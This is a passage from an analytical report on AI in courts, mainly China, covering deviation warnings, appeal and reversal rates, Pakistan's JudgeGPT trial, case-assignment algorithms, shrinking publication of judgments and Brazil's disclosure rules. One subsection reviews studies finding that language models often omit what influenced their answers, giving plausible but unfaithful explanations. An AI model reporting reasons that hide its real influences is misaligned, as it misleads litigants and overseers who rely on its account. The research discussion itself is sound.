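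Recording has not eliminated informal pressure, however. Other researchers found that court leaders avoided registering their interventions, whether lawful or not. Leaders have enough influence over judges' careers to discourage judges from recording the interventions themselves, and an entry can trigger an investigation that harms everyone involved. The SPC's 2021 guidance on supervision does not explicitly forbid oral instructions, and it lets leaders supervise cases outside the four types when they consider it necessary. Recorded supervision is probably better than secret supervision for a judge who wants to resist. But a platform can record only what people do on it, so it may capture a formal warning about a draft and miss a private conversation about the same draft.

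### How often do judges override a warning?

No Chinese court appears to have published how often its deviation warnings fire, or how often judges keep the draft that triggered one. The available figures describe the size of the systems, and a system with many models may still rarely produce a warning. By June 2024, Shanghai's courts had built 1,390 models and embedded more than 320 of them in their software, according to Jia. Fan mentions an earlier Shanghai system with 23 explicit warning points and one in Taizhou with 60 risk indicators.

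As with risk scores, an override rate alone would not show whether judges were rejecting good warnings or bad ones. A low number of warnings would also be ambiguous, because judges who know the threshold can write their drafts to stay within it, and the system will then record no deviation.

To measure that effect, a court could switch on the warnings in a randomly chosen half of its divisions, then compare both the first drafts that judges enter and the final judgments across the two halves. If first drafts moved closer to the norm in the divisions with warnings, judges would be conforming before the software had flagged anything. Independent reviewers could then read a sample of cases from both halves, without knowing which half each case came from, to see whether the judgments had improved or only become more alike.

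## What do appeal rates reveal about AI-assisted judging?

Courts already track appeal and reversal rates. The appeal rate is the share of decided cases that someone appeals. The reversal rate is the share that a higher court changes or sends back, out of either all decided cases or only the appealed ones. Both rates might rise if AI made judgments worse, but they also depend on what the losing party notices, which AI can change too.

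### When does a loser appeal?

A losing party has a reason to appeal when

pS > C

Here p is the party's estimate of the chance of reversal, S is the amount at stake, and C is the money, time and worry an appeal would take, valued in yuan. Lin has lost 500,000 yuan. If C is 25,000 yuan, an appeal is worthwhile if she thinks her chance is above 5%. If only 100,000 yuan were at stake and C were the same, she would need to think her chance was above 25%.

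The condition does not include whether the judgment is right. Lin has to estimate p from what she can see, mainly the signed judgment. If a model wrote persuasive reasons for it, she may put her chance at 3% instead of 10% and decide not to appeal, even though the court compared her case with the wrong ten judgments.

This can hide a large rise in errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 judgments are wrong and 40% of the losers in those cases notice and appeal, which makes 40 appeals. The court then adopts software that raises the number of wrong judgments to 150 but writes so well that only 25% of the losers in those cases notice and appeal. Appeals fall by about 6%, to an average of 37.5, even though errors have risen by half.

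| Invented court with 1,000 cases | Wrong judgments | Losers in those cases who notice and appeal | Appeals | Errors left if all these appeals succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| More errors, harder to notice | 150 | 25% | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| Fewer errors, as easy to notice as before | 90 | 40% | 36 | 54 |
| Same errors, but losers see the system output | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |

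A court that made many more mistakes would report only 37 or 38 appeals, compared with 36 for a court that made fewer. The court that left the fewest errors uncorrected would have the highest appeal rate, because it told losing parties what the software had contributed.

The reversal rate does not solve the problem. Some people appeal without good grounds. Suppose another 60 losers do so both before and after the court adopts the error-prone software, and all of them fail. The share of appeals that succeed then falls from 40% to 38.5%, which also looks like an improvement.

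Losing parties can use AI too. A chatbot that finds possible mistakes in a judgment and drafts the grounds of appeal raises p and lowers C, so appeals could increase without any change in the judging.

To count errors, someone has to read judgments that nobody appealed. Worledge and colleagues came close with their random sample of default cases in Los Angeles, because defendants who never answered the claim are unlikely to appeal.

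### What a reversal shows

A reversal at least shows that a second court disagreed with the first. It need not mean that the first judge made a mistake, because the appeal court may know more. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AppealCase*, matched 10,000 Chinese civil judgments with the judgments on appeal. Private lending was the most common type of dispute. In 4,519 of the pairs, a party submitted new information on appeal, usually new evidence. If Lin found the restaurant's accounts after the trial and won her appeal with them, the first judge might still have decided correctly on the file available at the time. (Half of the pairs end in reversal because of how the researchers built the dataset, so it does not show how often Chinese courts reverse.)

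A decision to uphold a judgment is also ambiguous. Fewer than 10% of appellants in the United States win, and overworked appeal judges may use this low rate as a shortcut and assume that the lower court was right. In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) tested this by examining what happened when legislatures added judges, using over 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeal courts. Each extra judge was associated with a 0.5-point rise in the percentage of judgments reversed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 0.3-point fall to a 1.3-point rise, so the question remains open. It matters for AI because if AI helps trial courts decide more cases, appeal courts will receive more appeals even if the appeal rate stays the same.

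AI could also reduce reversals if both courts use the same system. Suppose that 40 losing parties appeal with good grounds. Appeal judges who read each full file themselves might correct 32 of the judgments. If they start from the same software's summaries, which leave out evidence that the trial judges never saw, such as a voice message, they might correct only 20. The reversal rate would fall even though the trial judgments were no better.

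### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The best evidence on how an AI assistant affects appeals comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges from 118 districts. The judges volunteered and made up about half of the country's trial judiciary. The assistant, JudgeGPT, is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Like Shenzhen's system, it uses retrieval. For each question, the model receives the ten best-matching passages from about 128,000 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes. The answer cites these passages in footnotes that the judge can open.

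The trial had three arms:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training in how to use it.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges, the control group, received only the general course.

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the model's answers against the sources.

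Training made a large difference to how much judges used the tool. Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts than the control group. Judges who had the tool but only the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts than the control group. Part of this gap arose because most of the judges with targeted training started months before the others. But 40 weeks after receiving access, they had logged in nearly 60 times each and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for the general-course group.

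In the control group, about 55% of the judges who answered the follow-up survey also said they used some AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares judges who had a specialised tool with judges many of whom had a general one.

#### What the judges asked for

The chat logs offer rare evidence of how much judges delegate to the model. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted the model to write, edit or format the text, much as judges in Shenzhen typically do. In another fifth, judges delegated the substance by asking the model to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

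Targeted training led judges to use the model more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where the risk of invented answers is greater. It also appears to have led them to make the decision themselves more often before asking the model to carry it out.

Judges delegated substance in about a fifth of their prompts, but this would be a much smaller share of their cases. A judge who sent 200 prompts in 40 weeks would have delegated substance in about 40 of them. Judges in the trial decided more than 100 cases a month on average, or about 1,000 in that time, so delegation would have affected about 4% of cases even if each of those 40 prompts concerned a different case. The logs do not record whether judges followed the answers or what they asked other chatbots.

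#### More cases resolved

Pakistan's court statistics cover districts, not individual judges, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in spring 2024. Compared with a share of zero, the median share of about 20% was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total of about 29,200. In surveys, judges with the tool did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

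The estimate is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole gain, each resolved about 32% more cases while sending only about five prompts a week. Another 492 judges received the same tool and training in September 2024, which may partly explain the estimate's size. The exposure measure excludes them, so if they mostly worked in the same districts, the estimate includes their extra cases in the earlier group's gain.

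The data may also contain an error. The paper's summary statistics give a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. The row may simply be mislabelled, but if those values entered the analysis, the estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out each region in turn, so a single unusual region probably does not explain the positive result.

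#### Slightly fewer appeals

Where the share of trained judges was 20 percentage points higher, there were about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a difference of less than 1% from the average of 19.35. For a district that resolves 29,200 cases a year, this means four or five fewer appeals out of about 565. The main estimate was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.08), and it was far from significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes.

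The result is some evidence against a surge of appeals, but we can infer little from it about errors. These appeals go to other judges within the trial courts, not to the provincial High Courts, whose reversals may take years to appear in the data. The figures also cover only the first year after the rollout began, which includes about nine months after the first judges started training. They do not show whether an appealed judgment came from a judge who had used JudgeGPT.

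Timing could also explain part of the fall. If a district resolved extra cases in November and the losers appealed in January, its 2024 appeal rate would drop because those appeals had not been filed yet.

The district figures also cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training, because the judges who received only the general course did not start until 2025. A slightly lower appeal rate can still mean more appeals in total. With 6.3% more cases, an average district would have roughly 30 more appeals to hear each year.

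Mehmood and colleagues also examined the quality of written judgments, using a sample from 259 judges. They had a language model compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model rated the later judgment higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 pairs without knowing which judgment was which. Their ratings agreed with the model's 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

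The improvement is statistically uncertain, and the judges submitted the judgments themselves as part of the course, so they may have picked their better work. Even if the improvement is real, the writing could be better and appeals slightly fewer because the judges became more accurate or because their mistakes became harder to notice.

### What happened when software assigned the cases?

Chinese evidence on appeals comes from a different use of software, assigning cases to judges. This software does not contribute to the reasons for a judgment, but courts introduced it at different times, so researchers can see how appeals change when an algorithm takes over a human task.

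Court staff or division heads used to choose the judge for each case. They could give hard cases to experienced judges, but they could also steer a case to a friend. From 2014 the SPC pushed courts to abandon this practice. Some provinces adopted random assignment, which follows fixed rules and ignores the features of the case and the judge. Others chose machine-learning systems, which use past cases to match new cases with judges.

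*Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025), a preliminary paper, uses 66 million court documents from 2014 to 2020 to study eight provinces that chose random assignment and 18 that chose machine learning. Zuo compared court divisions that had already switched with divisions that would later switch to the same kind of system. This comparison works if the timing of the switch was unrelated to existing trends in appeals. Zuo attributes the timing to budgets, procurement and the preferences of provincial leaders. But courts were also adopting the judicial responsibility reform and other smart-court tools in these years, and provinces that moved early on one reform may have moved early on others.

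After random assignment began, experienced judges no longer received the more complex cases. Each court division had about six more appeals per quarter, and the share of cases appealed rose by roughly three percentage points, from about 21%. The reasoning in judgments became about 47 characters shorter and cited slightly fewer legal provisions.

Zuo interprets this as a modest decline in performance, probably because some judges received cases that did not suit them. One reason to doubt this is that reversals rose by only 0.2 per division per quarter, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If judges had started making many more mistakes, more of the six extra appeals should have succeeded, unless the appeal courts also missed the mistakes.

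Zuo acknowledges that people may appeal for other reasons. They might regard the newly assigned judge as inexperienced or believe that the higher courts have become less corrupt. In the second case, more appeals would suggest growing trust in the courts.

Machine-learning assignment had no significant effect on appeals, reversals or the length of the reasoning. The estimate was 0.9 fewer appeals per division per quarter, with a margin of error of about three either way, so a rise as large as the one under random assignment is unlikely. Zuo suggests that the software mostly reproduced the human assignments in its training data. If so, it did about as well as the people it replaced, but it may also have copied their favouritism.

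### When courts measure judges by their reversals

Zuo measured performance by the number of cases processed, the appeal rate and the reversal rate, drawing on the SPC's 2011 guideline for evaluating courts. The guideline is evidence of what courts valued at the time, but the rules may have changed by 2026. *The Fall of the Patron Saint of Justice* (Zhu, 2024) also describes the share of appealed cases that a higher court reverses or sends back as a key performance indicator for Chinese judges. Where assessments affect a judge's rank and bonus, as Fan describes, the judge has a personal interest in this figure.

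A judge can lower these rates by making better decisions, but there are other ways. The judge could press the parties to settle or withdraw, which leaves nothing to appeal. The judge could also ask the appeal court informally how it would decide, which makes the appeal a formality. In a close case, the judge could rule against whichever party is less able to appeal. If Zhao has a lawyer and Lin cannot afford one, ruling for Zhao makes an appeal less likely.

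AI could make this easier. Huang and colleagues propose using models to predict reversals and help first-instance courts avoid mistakes. A judge could use such a warning to look again at weak evidence, but would also learn from it which result the appeal court was likely to uphold. Following the prediction improves justice only to the extent that the appeal court is right, and it gives that court fewer chances to reconsider its approach.

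#### Friends in the appeal court

Reversals can also reflect personal ties between judges. Judges from an intermediate court sometimes move down to a primary court, often as leaders, before a promotion. Their former colleagues then hear appeals from that court and may want to help a friend, particularly one who could soon be in a position to help them.

Zhu traced judges' names through published judgments and found 2,397 such moves between 2014 and 2020. Zhu then compared civil appeals from courts that received a judge with appeals from courts where no judge had moved in or out. The share of appealed cases that the intermediate court reversed or sent back was about two percentage points lower for the receiving courts in the year of the move and in each of the next three years. (The abstract gives a fall of 8.4 points, which does not match the detailed results.) The difference grew to around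 three points when Zhu excluded cases decided by the newly arrived judge, so other judges in the same court seem to have benefited too.

Zhu found no sign that the new arrival taught colleagues to write better judgments, which would have been an innocent explanation. The number of appeals did not fall, and first-instance judges did not give longer reasons. In the appeals that failed, the intermediate court's reasons became shorter, though the change was statistically significant only in the second year after the move. Reversals did not change when judges moved up to the intermediate court or when legal assistants moved down, two kinds of move that would give appeal judges less to gain from doing favours.

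The evidence for favouritism is fairly good but not conclusive, because the length of the reasons is a crude measure of quality. A good court leader could help judges reach better decisions without making their judgments longer. Language models will make this measure less useful, since a judge can now generate several pages of reasons for any result in minutes. Researchers who study Chinese courts after 2024 will need another way to measure how much thought went into a decision.

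Zhu's finding also makes it harder to credit AI with a fall in reversals. If a primary court adopts a drafting system in the same year that a leader arrives from the intermediate court, either could explain the fall. An effect of two percentage points may be as large as any the software could plausibly have.

Zhu found that reversal rates calculated from judgments published on China Judgments Online were higher than the official rates. Judicial officials explained that appeal courts tend to upload their more complex cases. Comparisons over time can still be useful if this practice stays the same. But if a court changed what it published when it introduced new software, its reversal rate would appear to change even if the true rate did not.

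### Fewer appeals in the internet courts

China's three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, seem at first to offer more direct evidence. They opened in 2017 and 2018 to hear internet-related disputes, such as those over online shopping, loans and copyright. Parties file claims, submit evidence and attend hearings online. Li's conference paper *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation* compared these cities with others that had no internet court, using 114,118 judgments in internet-related disputes from 2010 to 2020.

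The internet courts attracted about 1,695 more cases per city every half-year. Li attributes this to cheaper litigation, which leads people to bring claims they would otherwise have dropped or settled. Despite the extra work, cases finished faster and the appeal rate fell by 15 percentage points. After Li controlled for each city's economy, population and number of mobile phone users, the fall was 11 points and significant only at the 10% level.

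Li treats the appeal rate as a measure of fairness, reasoning that people who receive a fair judgment are more likely to accept it. But the mix of cases also changed. Procedural cases grew by about 1,037 per half-year, while cases decided on their substance grew by 624. Procedural cases include rejected filings and withdrawn claims, and withdrawn claims leave little to appeal.

Suppose a city had 100 published decisions, 20 of them on appeal, and its new internet court added 100 withdrawals to the total. The share of decisions that were appeals would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the number of appeals hadn't changed. Cheaper litigation may also bring in smaller disputes, where an appeal is less often worth the cost. With only three pilot cities, chance could have affected the result too.

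Li also used a language model to score 9,526 judgments on a 100-point scale for their language, fact-finding and reasoning. Compared with cities that had no internet court, scores rose by 1.6 points in Hangzhou but fell by 5.7 in Beijing and 3.0 in Guangzhou. Li suggests that Hangzhou's court received more attention because it was the first internet court, and worked harder to maintain its standards. The results for Beijing and Guangzhou suggest a less favourable conclusion than the overall fall in appeals does, although a model's scores do not prove quality.

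These appeal rates don't isolate the effect of AI, because the internet courts introduced it together with online hearings, specialist judges and other new technologies. Parties may have appealed less because they could attend from home, because the judges knew the subject, or because the disputes were smaller. A judge can hold an online hearing without using AI to decide anything, and the judge in Lin's case could use a model to draft a judgment after an ordinary courtroom hearing.

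Official claims about low reversal rates need the same care. A court trying to show that AI leads parties to accept its judgments could choose between very different figures for the same work. Suppose it closes 1,000 cases, 400 through settlement or withdrawal and 600 by judgment. Losing parties appeal 60 of the judgments, and the higher court reverses six. The reversal rate is 0.6% of closed cases, 1% of judgments or 10% of appeals. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first may think that appeals almost never succeed.

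The studies by Zuo, Zhu and Li do not isolate the effect of AI-assisted judging on appeals in China. Shenzhen's figures on closed cases cannot do so either, because they do not show how the losing parties responded. A useful study would compare appeal rates when judges used a machine-written draft with rates when they did not, in cases with the same kinds of dispute and the same sums at stake.

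## What can parties and the public see of the system's part?

Chinese judgments do not show whether they began as a machine-written draft. Lin therefore cannot tell, and neither can a researcher who wants to compare appeals in cases with and without such drafts. The courts publish a good deal about their software, but most of it describes a system in general rather than its part in a particular case.

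### Five things a court could disclose

| What the court could disclose | Who needs it most | What Chinese courts disclose now |
|---|---|---|
| That a system exists, and what it does | The public and lawyers | A fair amount, in white papers, press conferences and procurement documents |
| That the judge used it in this case | The parties, appeal judges and researchers | Usually nothing beyond citywide totals |
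| What it produced | The parties and appeal judges | Only what the judge leaves in the judgment, without a label |
| What the judge changed | Appeal judges and researchers | Nothing, although Shenzhen's system keeps logs |
| How developers built and tested it | Researchers, the public and experts who advise a party | Broad descriptions of the training data, but no known error rates |

China is most open about the existence of its systems. A public tender for the second phase of Shanghai's "digital court" describes each function of the planned software. Judges will be able to see and edit the facts the software extracts for each type of case, and look up the extraction rules. A litigant could learn from the tender that judges can correct these facts, but not whether the judge in their own case did so.

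The 2022 opinion directs courts to explain what a product can do, but it does not direct judges to tell the parties when they use one. Lin cannot learn from a citywide total of assisted cases, such as Shenzhen's, whether her case was among them.

A judge's changes to a draft can be hard to interpret, and their content matters more than their number. One judge might rewrite every sentence for style without noticing that the draft omits the voice message about the restaurant's profits, while another might check the whole file and change one figure. If the draft mentioned the voice message and the judge deleted it, an appeal judge would want to know why. Comparing drafts with final judgments across many cases would also help the courts. The Shenzhen guidelines on AI agents warn that core judicial powers could be "hollowed out", and a court can hardly detect that without such comparisons.

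Yicai reports the types of training data and the approximate size of the original model. A researcher cannot tell from these details how often the system omits evidence or misclassifies a dispute.

### The shrinking public record

Outsiders who cannot inspect a system can still study the judgments of the courts that use it, if those judgments are public. The SPC's 2016 rules require courts to publish a judgment within seven working days of its taking effect, with five exceptions, according to the legal technology company Delilegal. But the number of documents courts put online fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 14.9 million in 2021, 10.4 million in 2022 and about 5.0 million in 2023. It rose to 9.7 million in 2024 and 11.0 million in 2025, still little more than half of the 2020 figure.

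Caseloads did not shrink in the same way. Courts concluded 45.3 million cases in 2023, according to the SPC's 2024 work report, so they published about 11 documents for every 100 cases. In 2025 they concluded 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases, according to the 2026 work report, and published about 30 documents per 100. These ratios are rough because the two totals may cover different kinds of case, and some cases do not end in a document that courts have to publish.

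In January 2024 the SPC opened a national database of judgments that only court staff can search. The public got a much smaller library of selected cases, which held just over 3,700 rulings early on (SCMP, *China's top court launches new database of verdicts*). The SPC also promised to publish all rulings that could warn or educate the public (SCMP, *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop judgments shared online*). Such rulings may be useful to read, but they are not a representative sample because they are chosen for their lessons.

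#### Counting what is missing

Chinese courts do not systematically publish totals for each court, so researchers have to estimate how many judgments are missing. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, describe a method that statisticians used in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order. If researchers find k judgments and the highest case number among them is m, the standard estimate of the total is

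total = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

With 40 published judgments and a highest case number of 400, the estimate is 409 cases, so the division published about 10% of them. The method assumes that the published case numbers are spread evenly, so the estimate will be too low if a court withholds most of its cases from the end of the year. Checks against 110 known totals gave median errors of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative cases.

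Between 2013 and 2018, courts published roughly 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases, such as Lin's. Courts in coastal provinces tended to publish more than those in the west. Wu and Yang do not yet know whether the recovery since 2024 extends to all regions and types of case.

Published judgments may also not stay online. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, used a dataset of 42 million cases to study criminal judgments that later disappeared from the website. More than 600,000 disappeared between 2020 and 2021. Some politically sensitive categories became harder to find, but the deletions looked partly ad hoc, with no single political pattern.

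Some local courts also began replacing the names of judges, assistants and clerks with "XXX" and hiding case numbers. The SPC called this improper in January 2026 and ordered the courts to correct it, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). Researchers need case numbers to use the serial-number method, and those outside the courts need judges' names to repeat Wu Yuhao's comparison of how individual Beijing judges sentence.

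#### Why the gaps matter for AI

Missing judgments can hide bias or create the appearance of it. Suppose courts decide 1,000 disputes in which one party says the money was a loan and the other says it was an investment, and the lender wins 600. If the courts publish 300 of the lender's wins and 100 of the losses, an outsider will see lenders winning 75% of the time instead of 60%. The outsider then has no sound benchmark for judging the list in Lin's case, where the lender won nine times out of ten. Missing judgments also distort tests for bias between groups. If courts withhold the harshest sentences for one group, that group will appear to be treated more leniently than it is.

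*Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (Liebman, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) found missing data even in a collection of more than a million documents from Henan province. The website also keeps changing, so outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the set of judgments a court used to train its model.

Courts are better placed than parties or the public to test AI for bias. In a statement translated in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023), the Supreme People's Court proposed using the internal database to look for suspicious links between successful lawyers and particular judges. The same records could be used to test AI for bias, but only court staff could run the tests.

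#### The official reasons

The SPC gave three reasons for publishing less. First, the website was hard to search and its judgments were inconsistent. Second, publication had caused harm, such as when employers rejected workers after finding their labour disputes online, or when businesses struggled to get loans. Third, companies were copying judgments in bulk to build commercial products, and criminals were using the data for extortion.

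The harm to individuals is a serious reason to remove names and withhold some cases. Poor search tools are a reason to improve the website, since removing judgments does not make the rest easier to search. The security argument might justify limits on bulk downloads, but these would also obstruct independent researchers unless the courts gave them other access. There may be other motives too. In Pekingnology's *He Haibo says China's online publication of judgments must NOT regress*, Tsinghua law professor He Haibo lists national security, social stability and the government's image among the pressures on publication.

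None of the SPC's three reasons justifies keeping the system's output from Lin. She already knows the private facts of her own dispute, and showing her ten search results would not expose millions of judgments to copying. The SPC also distinguishes disclosure to the parties from publication to everyone, so a court may tell Lin more than it puts online.

### Reasons written after the decision

Lin may read the whole judgment and still not learn why she lost. Judges in Shenzhen typically decide first, then have a model write the reasons from the file and the chosen result. The model has no access to what persuaded the judge. If the judge distrusted Lin because of her manner, the model can produce a sound argument from the bank record and the chat message, and the judgment will not mention the distrust.

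Lin can still use the reasons to check whether the cited law exists, whether the evidence supports the stated facts and whether the conclusion follows. If the argument fails any of these tests, the judgment has a defect, whatever its cause. But passing them does not rule out bias or deference, because a judge could give the same argument for a decision reached fairly or unfairly.

Human judges, too, may settle on a result by intuition and find the legal argument later, and in many courts a clerk or assistant writes the first draft. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Eric Posner called the gap between how judges decide and how they publicly justify it the "paradox of the official story". Models learn to write from those public justifications. It would be unfair to reject a model's draft merely because it was written after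 the decision.

A model still differs from a human assistant in some ways. An assistant who attended the hearing may know why the judge disbelieved Lin, and may object that the result "won't write". A model can also identify weaknesses, but a judge who asks it only for supporting reasons is less likely to learn of them. The same model may also draft for hundreds of judges, so an argument it regularly omits will be missing from many judgments, whereas human assistants tend to overlook different arguments.

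A court that has saved the file, the instructions and the model version can generate the draft again. In this respect the model is easier to check than a judge, who cannot decide the same case again with no memory of it. The court could also ask the model for reasons in Lin's favour and compare the two drafts.

#### Do models report what influenced them?

When the model itself recommends the result and then explains it, the explanation can be plausible, or seem reasonable to a reader, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in law an unfaithful explanation can look principled while concealing biased or arbitrary patterns.

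Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used 498 multiple-choice questions to test 12 reasoning models this way. These models write working notes before they answer, and the notes acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the overall figure was 53.9%.

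A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working notes but only 28.6% of the final answers. This gap matters for Lin because a judgment resembles a final answer, and the parties would not normally see the notes. Final answers may be shorter, which could explain part of the gap. The figures also depend on how the responses are classified. Three methods applied to the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. None of the questions required a model to decide a lawsuit.

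*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a more basic reason for doubt. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. The paper also argues that current tests of faithfulness do not suit such explanations, partly because a model may respond differently each time. A low score on one of these tests is therefore a reason for caution, not a measured rate of deception.

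*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which a model's stated reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem. In other cases, the model had settled on an answer long before it stopped writing. Drafting for a judge who has already decided resembles the second case, because the model does not need the reasons to find the result. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this arrangement by giving models a fixed outcome and asking only for a justification. It measures how the justifications differ between demographic groups, which could reveal unequal treatment in the drafts but not what caused the decision.

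#### True reasons that don't help

Even an accurate explanation can mislead a losing party. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how 20 language models explained refusals made under fixed rules, such as those for public housing in the United States. One family was refused because it had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was sufficient grounds. A model mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still have been refused because of the home.

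The explanation helps only if it mentions, for every independent ground for refusal, at least one fact the person can change. In cases with several grounds, 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave a complete, true reason failed this test. The strongest models passed in 92% to 99% of such cases, but several reasoning models did much worse when there were four or more independent grounds. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the open models that had room to improve.

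A court weighs evidence instead of applying a fixed checklist, so these percentages do not apply to judgments, but the same problem can arise. Suppose the judge concludes that Lin's chat message proves a loan and that she never passed the money to the restaurant, and either finding is enough to decide against her. If the draft mentions only the finding about the restaurant, Lin may pay for an appeal, produce the missing bank record and still lose because of the message. A judge can reduce this risk by telling the model to state every independent ground for the result.

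### Brazil's rules on disclosure

Brazil has much more detailed rules. Its National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, adopted *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) to govern judicial AI. The resolution lists contestability among its principles and defines it as the possibility of questioning and reviewing AI results.

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) requires courts to register their systems on a national platform called Sinapses. The CNJ must publish a plain-language list of these systems with the risk level of each, and electronic case systems must display the models in use and their versions. Courts must assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights and publish the conclusions. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders can see audit and monitoring reports.

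The rules require much less disclosure about individual judgments. Courts must tell people clearly when a service they receive uses AI, but judges may choose whether to mention AI use in the text of a decision. If generative AI helped to write the decision, the court's internal system must record this automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. A Brazilian litigant in Lin's position could find out which models the court has, but she might not be able to see the record of their use in her own judgment.

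Menna Barreto (2026), who chairs the AI committee of a Brazilian lawyers' institute, confirms in *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?* that judges have no duty to disclose their use of AI. The resolution requires judges to review the output and holds them fully responsible, but in her reading it provides no sanction for a judge who fails to review it.

Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) explain in *JudgeGPT*, an article unrelated to the Pakistani chatbot, that Brazil has strong central governance and a shared commitment to digital records. Ferrari is a federal judge who helped draft the rules. But in November 2025 the judiciary's AI committee noted that courts were making little use of the Sinapses register (CNJ, 2025). The public can learn little from the register if courts do not fill it in. The committee also recorded a proposal that courts list their systems on their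 own websites.

Brazil's main advance over China is that it requires courts to record their use of generative AI in drafting judgments. If a court logs every use, an auditor could compare those judgments with others, even though the parties do not know which ones were drafted with AI.

### The case against disclosure

Telling losing parties that AI was used could provoke appeals that have nothing to do with errors. Lin might appeal because her judgment is labeled AI-assisted, even if the software only corrected the spelling. This is a good argument against a bare label, which raises suspicion without giving her anything to check. A list of the ten similar cases would let her make a specific objection, or see that the cases do resemble hers and save the cost of an appeal.

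Requiring judges to disclose their use of the court's own AI system could also lead some to turn to private chatbots that leave no record with the court. Liu told Yicai that many judges in China and abroad already use commercial chatbots such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT privately. Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI without always acknowledging it. Some judges do disclose their use voluntarily. A US appeal judge described asking a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", although the answer did not decide the case.

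Secrecy of deliberation is a stronger objection. Judges need to test ideas they later reject. A judge who expects the parties to read every prompt may stop asking for the best argument against a provisional view, which is one of the most useful questions to ask a model. This is a good reason to protect a judge's prompts and drafts. It applies less to the extracted facts and the similar cases, which come from the case file and a database and reveal little about the judge's thinking.

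Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their code. But Zheng Xi (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, argues that technology companies not only supply courts with tools but also process data, control programs and in effect take part in adjudication. The more a company's choices affect a case, the harder it is to justify keeping all of them secret. As a partial compromise, Brazil's resolution lets a court keep protected code off the national platform if it names the models, databases, versions and suppliers. Lin could also see the ten cases without learning how the company wrote the search program.

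People may exploit what they learn about the software. If Zhao's lawyer knows that certain words make it classify a claim as private lending, the lawyer will use them. Banks and other frequent litigants would benefit most, because they can adapt thousands of claims, while Lin may go to court once in her life. Frequent litigants can also work out some of these patterns from their own cases without disclosure, so secrecy may disadvantage Lin more than them. A court could limit gaming by keeping the detailed rules confidential and showing both parties the facts and the label the software produced in their case.

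Brazil's resolution adds that transparency must not harm the credibility of judicial decisions. A misleading label could damage that credibility without good reason. But if an accurate account of how the court produced a judgment would make people trust it less, withholding that account protects perceived legitimacy while making it harder for the parties to find a mistake.

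## Can a party challenge the system's part in a judgment?

Lin has lost and has 15 days to appeal. Suppose her lawyer suspects that the court's software treated the dispute as private lending from the day Zhao filed his claim. Chinese law offers several ways to challenge the judgment, but none was designed for challenging the software's part in it.

### At the hearing

The best time to object is before the judge decides. The parties help define the focus of the dispute, so Lin's lawyer can ask the court to make "loan or entrusted investment?" the first issue. This could undo the effect of a bad label even if nobody knows that the software chose it. It works only if someone on Lin's side notices that the issues were listed as if the money were a loan, and a defendant without a lawyer could easily miss this.

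Chinese civil procedure lets the parties examine each other's evidence, such as the bank record and the chat messages, but Lin has no comparable way to question the system's output. A list of similar cases is legal research and a set of suggested questions is a working aid, so the judge does not have to show Lin either.

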